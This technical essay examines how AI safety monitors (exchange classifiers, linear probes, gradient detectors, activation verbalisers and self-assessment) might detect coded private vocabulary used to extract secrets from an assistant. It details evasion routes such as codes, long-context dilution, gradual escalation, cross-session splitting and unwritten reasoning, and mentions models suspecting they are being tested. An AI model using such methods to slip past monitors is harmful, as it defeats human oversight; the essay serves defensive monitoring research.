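A disguise can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly when they were written plainly. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two disguises that split up the question and concealed the answer.

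The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first disguise and about half under the second. Either loss would seriously handicap someone who needs reliable answers to a long series of technical questions.

A reader could decode both disguises without the user's messages, so neither was a private vocabulary. Calling a party "the greenhouse" changes one word and probably reduces the assistant's performance very little. Claude Opus 4 is several generations old, and newer models may perform better with heavy disguises. Cunningham and colleagues were more worried by the gap between the two results than reassured by the performance losses, because the gap suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce performance less.

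Simple codes with a clear definition cost the user little, but they are also the easiest kind for an exchange classifier to understand.

### Flagging the definition itself

A classifier could also flag the message in which Leo announces his code. It would not need to decode any later message, and it could act before the assistant revealed anything.

At Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to "establish coded communication", along with requests for replies that nobody could understand without seeing the input. They describe this rule in their account of the classifier's training, but it is not in the example constitution they published for chemical weapons, which lists subjects such as acquiring and producing dangerous chemicals and gives examples of harmless topics. The classifier therefore learned rules about ways of hiding a subject as well as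 rules about the subjects themselves.

Stopping codes before they reached the model was a sensible rule when the output classifier couldn't see the user's messages, because a code might make the reply unreadable to it. The rule is less necessary for an exchange classifier, which can read the definition and the reply together. That classifier still benefits from training on the rule, though, since it is the same kind of classifier with more text to read. The red-teaming results therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from recognising codes and how much from seeing the replies in context.

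The main drawback of blocking every conversation that contains a definition is that people define terms all the time. Lawyers call someone "the Tenant" in a contract, programmers give projects codenames, and couples invent private expressions. Suppose users define a term in 0.5% of conversations with an assistant, and in one in a thousand of those they do it to hide something harmful. Out of a million conversations, the rule would block five harmful ones and 4,995 innocent ones. The refusal rate from this rule alone would be 0.5%, ten times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their whole production system.

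The rule would work better if it applied only when someone gives a secretive reason for the new term, or when the term replaces a subject the assistant must not discuss. Leo's message meets both conditions. But a couple planning their own surprise for Nora might also worry about her reading the screen, so even the narrower rule would sometimes flag innocent people.

The first prototype of Sharma and colleagues refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because the researchers had prioritized robustness. That figure covers refusals of every kind, and the rule on codes may have contributed only a little. After they expanded the list of harmless topics and adjusted the thresholds, among other changes, a later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

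Flagging definitions also misses codes that form through repeated use or gradual drift, because no one ever defines them. A definition is probably more useful as a reason to look closely at the rest of the conversation. For instance, a two-stage system could respond to a definition by sending the conversation to the larger classifier without blocking anyone.

### Tests on dialogue and references back

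Seeing the whole conversation helps a classifier only if it can use that context to interpret coded words. Llama-Guard-3-8B missed 92% of the coded requests in the Doublespeak experiments, although the requests themselves contained examples of the code word's new use. Other tests suggest that classifiers vary widely in how well they use context.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) compared classifiers on 972 dialogues, each with three user messages. In 750 of them, written by people, the user gradually moved toward a harmful request. The other 222 were ordinary chats. The paper reported AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

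| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.695 |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 0.997 |

The researchers' own system, CRA-Net, tracks how a conversation changes, including how far it moves from its starting topic and whether the assistant refuses less often. They trained it entirely on artificial conversations. Qwen3Guard did best despite being smaller than Llama Guard, so size isn't the only thing that matters. Both ready-made classifiers had scored close to 1 on the artificial conversations, which would have given a misleading impression of Llama Guard.

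Even the near-perfect score needs some caution, because the harmful dialogues and the ordinary chats came from different collections, and a classifier might separate them partly by style or subject. The harmful dialogues also moved toward openly harmful requests, while Leo's last message looks harmless.

A closer parallel is a question that refers back to an earlier message. If Leo mentions the party and then asks "When does it start?", the word "it" has no useful meaning outside the conversation. CoSafe is a collection of harmful dialogues built around such references. Mishra and colleagues examined a set of 1,800 conversations based on CoSafe and found that every conversation in the class they wanted to detect had three user messages, while every comparison conversation had one. A program that only counted messages would have had a perfect AUROC, so a high score on this set doesn't show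 that a classifier understands the references.

They built their own benchmark to avoid this. Each artificial harmful session has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, and all sessions have eight user messages. A test for private vocabulary could also give both conversations the same last message, as with Leo and Priya, and count a pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. A classifier that ignored the earlier messages would then score zero, or at most 25% if it decided at random, instead of the 50% it would get if each verdict were counted separately.

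Similar pairs could also serve as training data. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a related method, in which a language model rewrites existing safety examples as conversations. The model is instructed not to make every message openly dangerous, and to judge the assistant's behaviour across the whole conversation. Researchers could use the same method to generate conversations in which an ordinary word takes on a private meaning, sometimes for a harmful purpose and sometimes not.

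### When extra text gets in the way

Giving a classifier more text can also make it worse. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied assistants that look up documents and add them to the user's request. It compared the verdicts of five language models, acting as safety classifiers, on 6,795 harmful requests with and without harmless Wikipedia passages added. The verdict changed for about 11% of the requests, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. When the classifiers judged replies instead, about 8% of verdicts changed.

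A single passage caused most of this effect, and using as many as ten made only a modest difference. Telling the models to reason for longer or adjusting their instructions for the extra context helped only slightly. This matters for the greenhouse conversation because most messages in a long chat are as irrelevant to the party as a Wikipedia article.

Conversational context does not always make a classifier less accurate. In a test on legal ethics in *Poly-Guard* (2025), Amazon's Bedrock guardrail caught 29.6% of harmful requests and 31.7% of harmful conversations, and its false-positive rate fell from 10.8% on requests to 4.3% on conversations. But its recall was poor in both settings.

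In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested classifiers on much longer texts. They hid a short harmful or harmless passage in neutral text from Wikipedia and increased the total length from about 250 words to 32,000. Averaged over 15 classifiers and settings, the share of harmful passages caught fell by 50 percentage points. Accuracy on harmless texts barely changed, so the classifiers were becoming more likely to label any text safe, rather than more erratic in general.

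Recall could have fallen because the text was longer or because harmful content made up a smaller share of it. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues padded the text to the same length with copies of the harmful passage instead of neutral filler. Recall fell from 85% to 68% with the copies and from 76% to 25% with neutral filler, so most of the loss came from the smaller share of harmful content. In six of the classifiers, the deciding token's attention to the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level.

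Performance fell much less for some classifiers than for others. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B went from 84% to 69%, while WildGuard-7B went from 86% to almost zero. When the filler came from real conversations with chatbots, the average recall of six classifiers also fell, from 68.7% at the shortest length to 27.3% at the longest.

In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, Sharma and colleagues found that the average input was about 19,300 tokens, or very roughly 14,000 words. A few very long inputs may have raised that average, but many users send far more text than a short safety benchmark contains.

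Private vocabulary is probably harder to detect in a long text than the passages in this experiment. Each passage was harmful by itself, so a classifier only had to find it. In Leo's case, a classifier must find both the naming message and the final question and combine them, because neither reveals the harmful intent alone.

One remedy that Chen and colleagues tested cuts the text into segments of between 64 and 512 words, judges each one separately, and flags the text if any segment looks unsafe. On texts with chat filler, this raised F1, a score that combines recall and precision, from 47 to 71. But if 600 words separate Leo's definition from his question, no segment contains both. The segment with the question could then be identical to one from Priya's conversation, in which case the 50% limit applies again.

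The researchers' other remedy keeps the text whole, so a term isn't separated from its definition. It strengthens the few attention heads that best pick out harmful passages, which raised F1 from 47 to 59, and it takes less compute. However, the researchers chose those heads because they respond to harmful text, and the heads may not respond to a harmless-looking definition. A third option could be to judge the segments separately but give the classifier a short glossary with each one, so that the definition stays with the question.

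### Context the classifier never receives

A classifier's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, may be smaller than the assistant's. For tests with eight or more passages, She and colleagues had to leave out Llama Guard 2 because most of the prompts no longer fitted. If a service gives the classifier only the most recent messages to get around this limit, a long discussion of tomatoes could leave Leo's definition outside the classifier's window but still inside the assistant's. The classifier couldn't then tell his conversation from any other with the same recent messages.

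*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 methods of spreading a harmful aim across several messages and examines how much a defender must observe to detect it. It distinguishes three levels of observation, shown here with examples from the greenhouse case.

| Level | What the defender can observe | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | The current message and reply, with at most a little nearby context | Leo asks for the time of the surprise party in plain words |
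| Session | One full conversation | Leo names "the greenhouse", then asks about it |
| Cross-session | Several linked conversations | Leo names it on Monday and asks about it on Wednesday |

An exchange classifier that reads the full conversation works at the session level. Li and colleagues point out that a defender at this level can update its estimate of the risk with each message and send the conversation for closer review once enough evidence has built up, even before the conversation ends. Updating the estimate this way suits codes that develop gradually.

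Their experiments covered only attacks that follow a single line of conversation, so their discussion of linking sessions is untested analysis. The need for such links is limited for private vocabulary, because Leo's code works on Wednesday only if the assistant has a stored note of Monday's definition. In that case, the service can give the classifier the same note.

Linking conversations matters more when someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, asks about each in a separate conversation, and combines the answers. Leo could ask in one conversation when the caterers need the kitchen and in another which train Nora's sister is catching, then work out the time of the party himself. The assistant needs no memory for this to work, so there is no stored definition to pass on. A defender would have to keep and compare records of many users' conversations, nearly all of them innocent,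 and could still miss the connection if Leo used two accounts.

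## Monitors that read the model's internal activity

An exchange classifier has to infer on its own what "the greenhouse" means, and it may be a smaller model than the assistant or receive less of the conversation. An internal monitor reads the activations from which the assistant computes its reply. If the assistant replies "Seven o'clock, and use the side gate", it has connected Leo's question with Nora's party, so that connection must have been somewhere in the activations, even though the text looks harmless. The activations also depend on everything else the assistant received, including the family's instruction to keep the party secret and any stored notes from earlier conversations.

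A monitor can miss a meaning that is present in the activations. Suppose a company trains a monitor on conversations about dangerous chemistry. Even if the assistant's activations perfectly represented "greenhouse" as a party, the monitor would give Leo a low score because its training didn't connect parties with harm. A monitor trained on people asking about secret parties in plain words might also miss him if the code word produces only a faint version of the pattern the monitor learned. Evidence that the activations contain a code word's meaning, such as the Patchscopes curves from the Doublespeak experiments, therefore doesn't show that a monitor would detect it.

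Newer models add another reason to monitor internal activity. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads an assistant's written reasoning might find a sentence linking the greenhouse to the party, but a model that can make that link without writing it down may leave the sentence out.

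### How a linear probe produces a score

The simplest internal monitor is a linear probe. At each token it computes

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

where ψ is the list of activations at that token and W is a list of weights, one for each activation, that the probe learns in training. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant b. The total is called a logit, written z. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a score between 0 and 1, so a logit of −3 gives about 0.05, a logit of 0 gives 0.5, and a logit of 3 gives about 0.95.

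A probe measures how far the activations lie along one direction. This works if the model represents harmful requests consistently, whatever their wording. A probe can read the activations of one layer, or those of several layers joined into one long list.

Probes add very little computation because the assistant has already computed the activations. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe on all layers of a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with four billion weights needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

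### Training for harm that comes late

A monitor that can stop a reply partway through must score every token, but its training labels usually apply to whole conversations. Suppose two training conversations begin identically, with Leo naming the greenhouse and asking about presents, but only the first is labeled "harmful". In the first, he then asks for the time, and the assistant tells him. In the second, he asks what to wear.

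The activations for the shared opening are the same in both conversations, so the probe must give that opening the same scores in both. If every token counts equally in training, the best compromise is a score of 0.5, so the probe would learn to score a harmless opening as half suspicious.

Anthropic's researchers made two changes to the training. They averaged the logits over 16 consecutive tokens:

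z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

This prevents a single odd token from causing a flag. They also used a softmax-weighted loss, meaning that the training error at each position counts in proportion to

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / the sum of exp(z̄/τ) over all positions

where τ controls how sharply the weighting favours high scores. They set it to 1.

Suppose the harmful conversation has 1,000 positions with an average logit of −4, followed by 20 with an average logit of 4. The opening would get 98% of the weight in the training error if all positions counted equally, but it gets less than 2% with softmax weights, because each late position counts e⁸, or about 3,000, times as much as an early one. Giving the opening a low score therefore adds very little to the training error, provided that the probe responds when the harm appears. In a harmless conversation, a few confident "harmful" scores receive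 most of the weight, so the same weighting penalizes false alarms heavily. This is appropriate when one flag is enough to block the rest of a reply.

In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit into a running value. The probe then stores only one number instead of the last 16 logits.

Averaging could make private vocabulary harder to detect. If "greenhouse" has a logit of 6 and the 15 tokens around it have logits of −2, the average is −1.5 and the score is only 0.18. Later tokens can also draw on the word's hidden meaning, which would raise their logits, but a message as short as "Seven o'clock" has few tokens that could do so. The researchers expected genuine harm to produce consistent evidence over many tokens, as a page of dangerous instructions would.

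### What the probe caught

To test the method, the researchers trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and ran it on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had sought harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of those red-teamers had contributed to the training data. The researchers set the threshold so the probe would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.

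The attack success rate was about 1.4% when the probe used activations from all layers, and higher when it used fewer. The all-layer probe did better than the smaller of the two external classifiers in Anthropic's two-stage system and almost as well as the larger one, which the company had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of the two training changes improved the probe, and it did best with both.

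The 1.4% may be too low, because the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared. They also cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about definitions buried further back.

Different layers may hold different readings of a word, which would explain why using all of them helps. But extra layers also give a probe more information of every other kind, which could explain the benefit too. The 1.4% covers many sorts of attack, with no separate figure for coded language, so the same test on private vocabulary could give a very different result.

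The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, possibly because it responded partly to dangerous subjects and not only to dangerous requests. A probe with that weakness might catch Leo but also flag the cousin who is ordering the cake.

### Combining a probe with an external classifier

Two detectors are most useful together when they make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% still get past both.

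The probe and the larger external classifier ranked the red-team exchanges less similarly than the two external classifiers did. Averaging the logits of the probe and the larger classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, whereas pairing the two external classifiers helped only modestly. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used for the test, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. Equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier, though, so the choice of weights probably doesn't explain the improvement.

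In the production version, the probe reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to an external classifier. The final logit is

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Suppose the classifier takes Leo's greenhouse literally and gives a logit of −3, and the system flags any exchange with a final logit above zero. A probe logit of 4 would give a final logit of 0.85, so the system would flag the exchange despite the classifier's mistake. A probe logit of 1 would give −0.8, and the system would let the exchange through. If the probe had not responded, the classifier would never have received the exchange.

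Anthropic tried this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Some of the flagged requests may have been genuine attacks, so the false-positive rate may be lower than 0.05%. The earlier two-stage system, which had no probe, refused 0.036%, so the probe's main advantages were greater resistance to attack and lower compute use. The new system used about an eighth of the earlier one's compute.

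### Reusing more than a probe can

A probe can only add up weighted activations, so it may miss a pattern that takes more computation to recognise. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues from 2025, compared three kinds of probe with a monitor made by retraining a copy of the assistant's last layer as a classifier. The monitor shares the assistant's earlier layers, and the assistant still uses its original last layer to write replies.

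The researchers trained the monitors on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. They tested the monitors on about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 from red-teamers, and on several sets of harmless ones. The monitors read only the prompts, not the replies. The table shows how much compute each monitor uses as a share of the main model's, and compares its performance with that of separate classifiers.

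| Monitor | Cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | Similar to a classifier costing 25% |

The costs of the reused-model monitors are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

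The first probe failed on long inputs because a small amount of harmful text has little effect on the average. If 20 tokens out of 2,000 concern the party, they get 1% of the weight. The moving-average probe keeps a running value, averages it with the score of each new token, and uses the highest value reached. If "greenhouse" scores 0.99 and the running value is 0.1, the new value is about 0.55. Compared with a probe that averages over 16 tokens, this one would respond much more readily to a single code word, but also to a single misleading word.

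The probe after an added question seems well suited to private vocabulary. The researchers appended text asking the model whether the input contained harmful biological information, then read the activations at the end. The question encourages the model to gather the relevant information there. For Leo's conversation, the added question could be whether somebody is trying to learn a secret that the assistant must keep. This would encourage the model to combine the naming message, the family's instruction and the conversation's last question. Nobody appears to have tested this on private vocabulary.

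Surprisingly, the retrained layer did worse on held-out examples resembling its training data than separate classifiers that matched it on the main test. The researchers suggest that it handled unfamiliar attacks better because it used a larger model's representations. That strength would help with codes that never appeared in training. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement.

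Using either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage of a two-stage system cut computing costs by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of performance. However, the red-teamers had not been trying to evade these monitors. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might be less reliable when attacked directly, partly because they are built into the model being attacked.

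Some detectors need no labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out individual neurons (single units inside a model) by looking at what text activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually not as well as trained classifiers.

### Gradients in long conversations

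Another internal signal comes from gradients. A gradient shows how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect how well it predicts a given text. GradSafe, a detector that researchers originally designed for single prompts, adds the word "Sure" after a prompt and computes the gradient for a selected set of weights. Unsafe prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so the score is

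S(x) = cos(g(x), g_unsafe)

where g(x) is the gradient for prompt x and g_unsafe is the average gradient for a set of known unsafe prompts. The score is 1 if the two point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested whether this signal survives when harmful intent is spread over several messages. They scored the user's messages in overlapping groups and gave each conversation its highest group score. The harmful conversations were 537 multi-message attacks written by people. The harmless ones were either 183 artificial conversations or 2,000 from WildChat, matched to the attacks in length.

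With groups of three messages, the AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.98 against the artificial conversations but only 0.76 against the real ones from WildChat. The threshold was even less reliable, since the one that worked best on the artificial set flagged 8.7% of the harmless conversations in that set but 90.9% of the real ones. The artificial conversations were easy to tell from attacks because they were polished, uncontroversial and mostly two messages long. Some of the WildChat conversations contained attack templates or other adversarial-looking text, which probably raised the 90.9% figure somewhat.

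The effect of adding context depended on the model. The table shows the AUROC against WildChat conversations.

| User messages scored together | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.59 |

On Llama, scoring each message by itself worked best. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught 51% of the attacks, compared with 32% when the detector scored all the messages together. Sheta and Masoudi suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful ones. Scoring single messages also worked better on the 156 attacks that relied on obfuscation, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.69 for groups of seven. But dilution can't explain the results on Qwen, where the detector did little better than chance and scoring all the messages together worked best by a small margin.

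Single-message scoring succeeded because many of these attacks contained at least one message that looked suspicious by itself. Detecting harmful intent in private vocabulary can still require context, since single-message scoring would give Leo's and Priya's last questions identical scores.

Gradual escalation, in which each message goes only slightly further than the last, is a closer comparison. Sheta and Masoudi used an automated method called Crescendo to generate 149 successful attacks of this kind. The detector's AUROC was 0.50, equivalent to chance, for single messages and 0.31 for groups of three, where the attacks usually scored lower than ordinary conversations. The attack messages were polite and neutral in wording, and the harmful material tended to appear in the assistant's replies, which the detector didn't read. They tried three adjustments to the detector, including subtracting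 the effect of earlier context, but none improved on the original.

These results don't carry over directly to probes, which read different signals and can also read the replies. A probe can also work without a selected group of messages, because the activations at each token already draw on the whole conversation. But a probe's threshold could fail in the same way if its developers set it using artificial conversations.

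### How a tool might read "party" from "greenhouse"

A probe produces only a number, so a reviewer can't tell from its output what was suspicious. An activation-to-text tool describes the activation in words. Patchscopes does this with an unmodified model, while newer tools use a model trained for the purpose. Activation oracles, for example, are models trained to answer questions about activations, using questions whose answers researchers already know.

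Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that doesn't need known answers. It uses two modified copies of the model:

1. The verbaliser receives one activation, here the full list of numbers for one token at one layer, and writes a short description.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original activation.
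3. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate.

If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, the error is ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is

1 − (average reconstruction error / average error from always guessing the mean activation)

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and their tools reached between 0.6 and 0.8. Before this training, both copies learned from summaries of text that Claude had written, because otherwise the verbaliser produced nonsense.

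In the greenhouse case, a monitor would save the activation for "greenhouse" in Leo's last message and give it to the verbaliser. A useful description might mention a surprise celebration or a secret event. The verbaliser should describe plants or a building for the same token in Priya's conversation. If it mentioned a celebration for both, its description of Leo's message would not count as evidence.

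The reconstructor also lets researchers test whether the meaning affects the reply. In one experiment, they edited the description of Claude Opus 4.6's plan to end a rhyme with "rabbit" so that it said "mouse", turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time. For Leo's conversation, they could replace "surprise party" with "building full of tomatoes" and see whether the assistant stopped giving the time of the party. A change would be evidence that the party meaning had contributed to the answer, which reading the description alone can't show.

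A simpler alternative is the Jacobian lens, which uses a mathematical map at each layer to list concepts the model represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably picks out intermediate ideas in a model's reasoning. It could list "party" at the greenhouse token without generating a paragraph for each activation.

Such tools may not add much when the transcript contains a clear definition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all the tests they used to measure whether descriptions became more informative. Likewise, a second copy of the assistant could read Leo's naming message and explain the code. The activation shows how the assistant interpreted the word when it answered, which is slightly different information.

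### How often the descriptions are wrong

The descriptions contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports how often claims made by Anthropic's tool for Claude Opus 4.6 were consistent with the text the model was reading. Claims about the general theme were consistent 64% of the time, claims about particular people or things 28%, and claims about details 24%. A description of Leo's message as being about a celebration would therefore deserve more trust than one that named Nora or gave a date.

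The same project trained its own tool on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. The share of the tool's claims that were plausible fell from 21% at the start of the reconstruction stage to 7.6% by the end of training. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a truthful description. A version first trained on deliberately false descriptions explained almost as much of the variance (0.68 compared with 0.70), although 99.3% of its claims were implausible.

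One possible explanation is that a few accurate words are enough for reconstruction. Even when told to invent everything, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that what a description said about the last word mattered most for reconstruction. This is a serious problem for private vocabulary, because a tool could reconstruct much of the activation by writing that the last word is "greenhouse" without mentioning the party.

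Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Suppose a tool wrongly mentions a secret event in 2% of its token descriptions for ordinary gardening conversations. A monitor that reads 50 tokens and flags any such mention would falsely flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of those conversations. Requiring mentions in at least three descriptions would reduce the rate to about 8%. Both figures assume that errors are independent, and requiring repetition will help less if the same mistake tends to recur at neighbouring tokens.

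A method that often invents details may still detect one well-defined theme accurately. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They read 50 tokens from each transcript and counted one clear mention as a sign. They found signs on 26% of problems from a popular coding test but in less than 1% of real Claude.ai conversations. The difference is in the expected direction, although nobody can directly check what the model suspected. Looking for any hidden meaning would be harder, because a monitor would have to identify which of many possible themes were relevant.

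The computation these tools need also limits where they can run. According to Anthropic, the method generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so it is impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. At 300 tokens per description, describing every token of a 2,000-token conversation would mean generating 600,000 tokens. A monitor could instead apply the method to only a few repeated nouns, such as "greenhouse", in conversations that a probe had already flagged.

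Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. But Anthropic's researchers use other methods to try to confirm what the descriptions suggest before fully trusting them. If a description mentioned a secret party, a reviewer would have good reason to check the transcript for the naming message, but the mention alone would be poor grounds for blocking Leo.

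### Where these monitors could miss Leo

A probe can read a code word at too early a layer. In the Doublespeak experiments on a 32-layer Llama model, the ordinary meaning of a code word was still much stronger than the hidden one at layer 12. A probe that read only the "greenhouse" token at that layer might detect little except a building. Reading later layers should help, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in early experiments that their probes' quality stayed high up to the final layer. The autoencoders for Claude read activations about two-thirds of the way through the model. No single layer is certain to be late enough for every code, which is a reason to use all of them. Another remedy is to read later tokens, because those at the end of Leo's question can draw directly on his naming message even in fairly early layers.

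Training data that lacks words with shifted meanings is harder to correct for. Suppose a probe trained on plain requests has a constant b of −3 and learns to add 6 to the logit for the word "party". A plain request then has a logit of 3 and a score of 0.95. If "greenhouse" carries only 40% of the party representation, it adds 2.4, which gives a logit of −0.6 and a score of 0.35. A threshold of 0.5 would miss the request even though the activations partly represent a party. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch Leo, but it would probably also flag many innocent people.

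Anthropic's training data did include some codes, because the rules that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used to generate examples restricted teaching the model new ciphers. But a probe trained on this data could learn to flag Leo's naming message without learning to interpret the code.

Researchers could check this by training one probe only on plain conversations and another on a mixture that includes private vocabulary. The mixture would also need harmless codes, or the probe might learn to flag every unusual nickname. They could then test both probes on pairs like Leo's and Priya's, using codes that were in neither training set. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

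Improving the probe or its training wouldn't reveal a code that only Leo and his cousin know, because the activations can't reveal more about it than the transcript does. When the assistant writes the note about meeting at the greenhouse, its activations may represent a glass building. A tool that reported this would describe the model accurately but wouldn't help anyone find out what Leo meant.

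## Asking the model to assess its own conversation

An activation-to-text tool is meant to put the assistant's reading of "the greenhouse" into words, but a company can also ask the assistant what the phrase means. If the assistant has just told Leo to come at seven and use the side gate, it has connected the greenhouse with Nora's party. The messages that let it make that connection are still in its context, and so is the family's instruction to keep the party secret.

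Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a version of this that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction, such as a request to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes a compact assessment that gives:

- whether the user may have asked for something harmful
- the type of harm
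- a score for how urgently a person should look at the conversation
- whether Claude declined the request
- the reason for the assessment, in one sentence

In Leo's case, the entry on refusal would show whether the attempt failed or a secret leaked. The reason could explain the code in one line to a reviewer who had never seen it.

According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, users don't see the instruction or the assessment, and neither becomes part of the later conversation. Claude therefore bases each assessment on the messages, not its earlier verdicts. This could work well for a code that forms gradually. Claude might find nothing to report after a remark about forty candles, but once someone asks for the time, it can consider all the earlier remarks.

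### Reusing the stored computation

Self-assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. For each token, every attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key helps determine how much weight later tokens give that token, and the value holds the information they take from it. Neither list changes when more text arrives, because both depend only on that token and the ones before it. The system can therefore keep the keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, and process only the new tokens.

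Suppose Leo's conversation, the family calendar and the instruction about secrecy come to 10,000 tokens. A separate safety model would have to process all of them, plus perhaps 2,000 tokens of safety rules, before giving a verdict. Claude has already processed the 10,000 tokens, so it only has to process an instruction of perhaps 40 tokens and write its assessment. Processing the new tokens still involves the 10,000 stored ones, so it takes a little more computation than in a short conversation, but the total is far smaller than for a separate model.

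凤凰网 reports that the assessments added less than 2% to computation on Anthropic's real traffic, and that each produced about ten tokens of structured output. Those ten tokens may not include an explanation, since a sentence of explanation would usually be longer. Some systems that use a separate safety model need nearly a quarter as much computation as the assistant itself.

Reusing the cache doesn't make the verdict worse, because a second copy of Claude would compute the same keys and values from the same text. Self-assessment therefore has the advantages of having a second copy observe the conversation, without the extra compute. It also avoids the problem of a classifier whose context window is too short to include Leo's definition.

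### Teaching a model to assess itself

The training had two stages, which 凤凰网 describes. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, studied the full safety rules and wrote model assessments of example conversations. Claude then learned to produce assessments like them. The researchers counted only the errors Claude made in the assessment itself:

L = − the sum of log p(xₜ | everything before xₜ), over the tokens t in the assessment

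Here p is the probability that Claude gives to the correct next token. The user's messages and Claude's reply contribute nothing to L, so Claude learns to describe a harmful exchange without learning to write one.

The second stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The researchers scored each assessment on whether it had the right format, correctly flagged a violation, and chose the right category and subcategory of harm. It also had to report correctly whether Claude had refused, and its priority score had to be close to the stronger model's.

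This training is probably why a short instruction is enough, since Claude has learned to apply the rules without reading them each time. But Claude can also learn to miss what the stronger model misses. If the stronger model took "greenhouse" literally in the example conversations, Claude would learn from its assessments to do the same.

### What the detection figures measure

When Claude Fable 5 assessed its own conversations, it flagged 78% of those that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues compared one automated judge with another, so these figures measure agreement between the two rather than how often Claude was right.

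Suppose there are 100 harmful conversations, and the stronger classifier flags 80. If self-assessment flags 78% of those, it catches about 62. It might also catch some, all, or none of the 20 that the stronger classifier missed, so its true recall could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. In this comparison, each of those 20 that it caught would count as a false positive. If the stronger classifier missed the harm in Leo's code, a self-assessment that explained the code perfectly would make the method's results look worse.

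The figures also cover misuse in general, with no separate result for private vocabulary. A model could score well by recognising harmful requests made in plain words.

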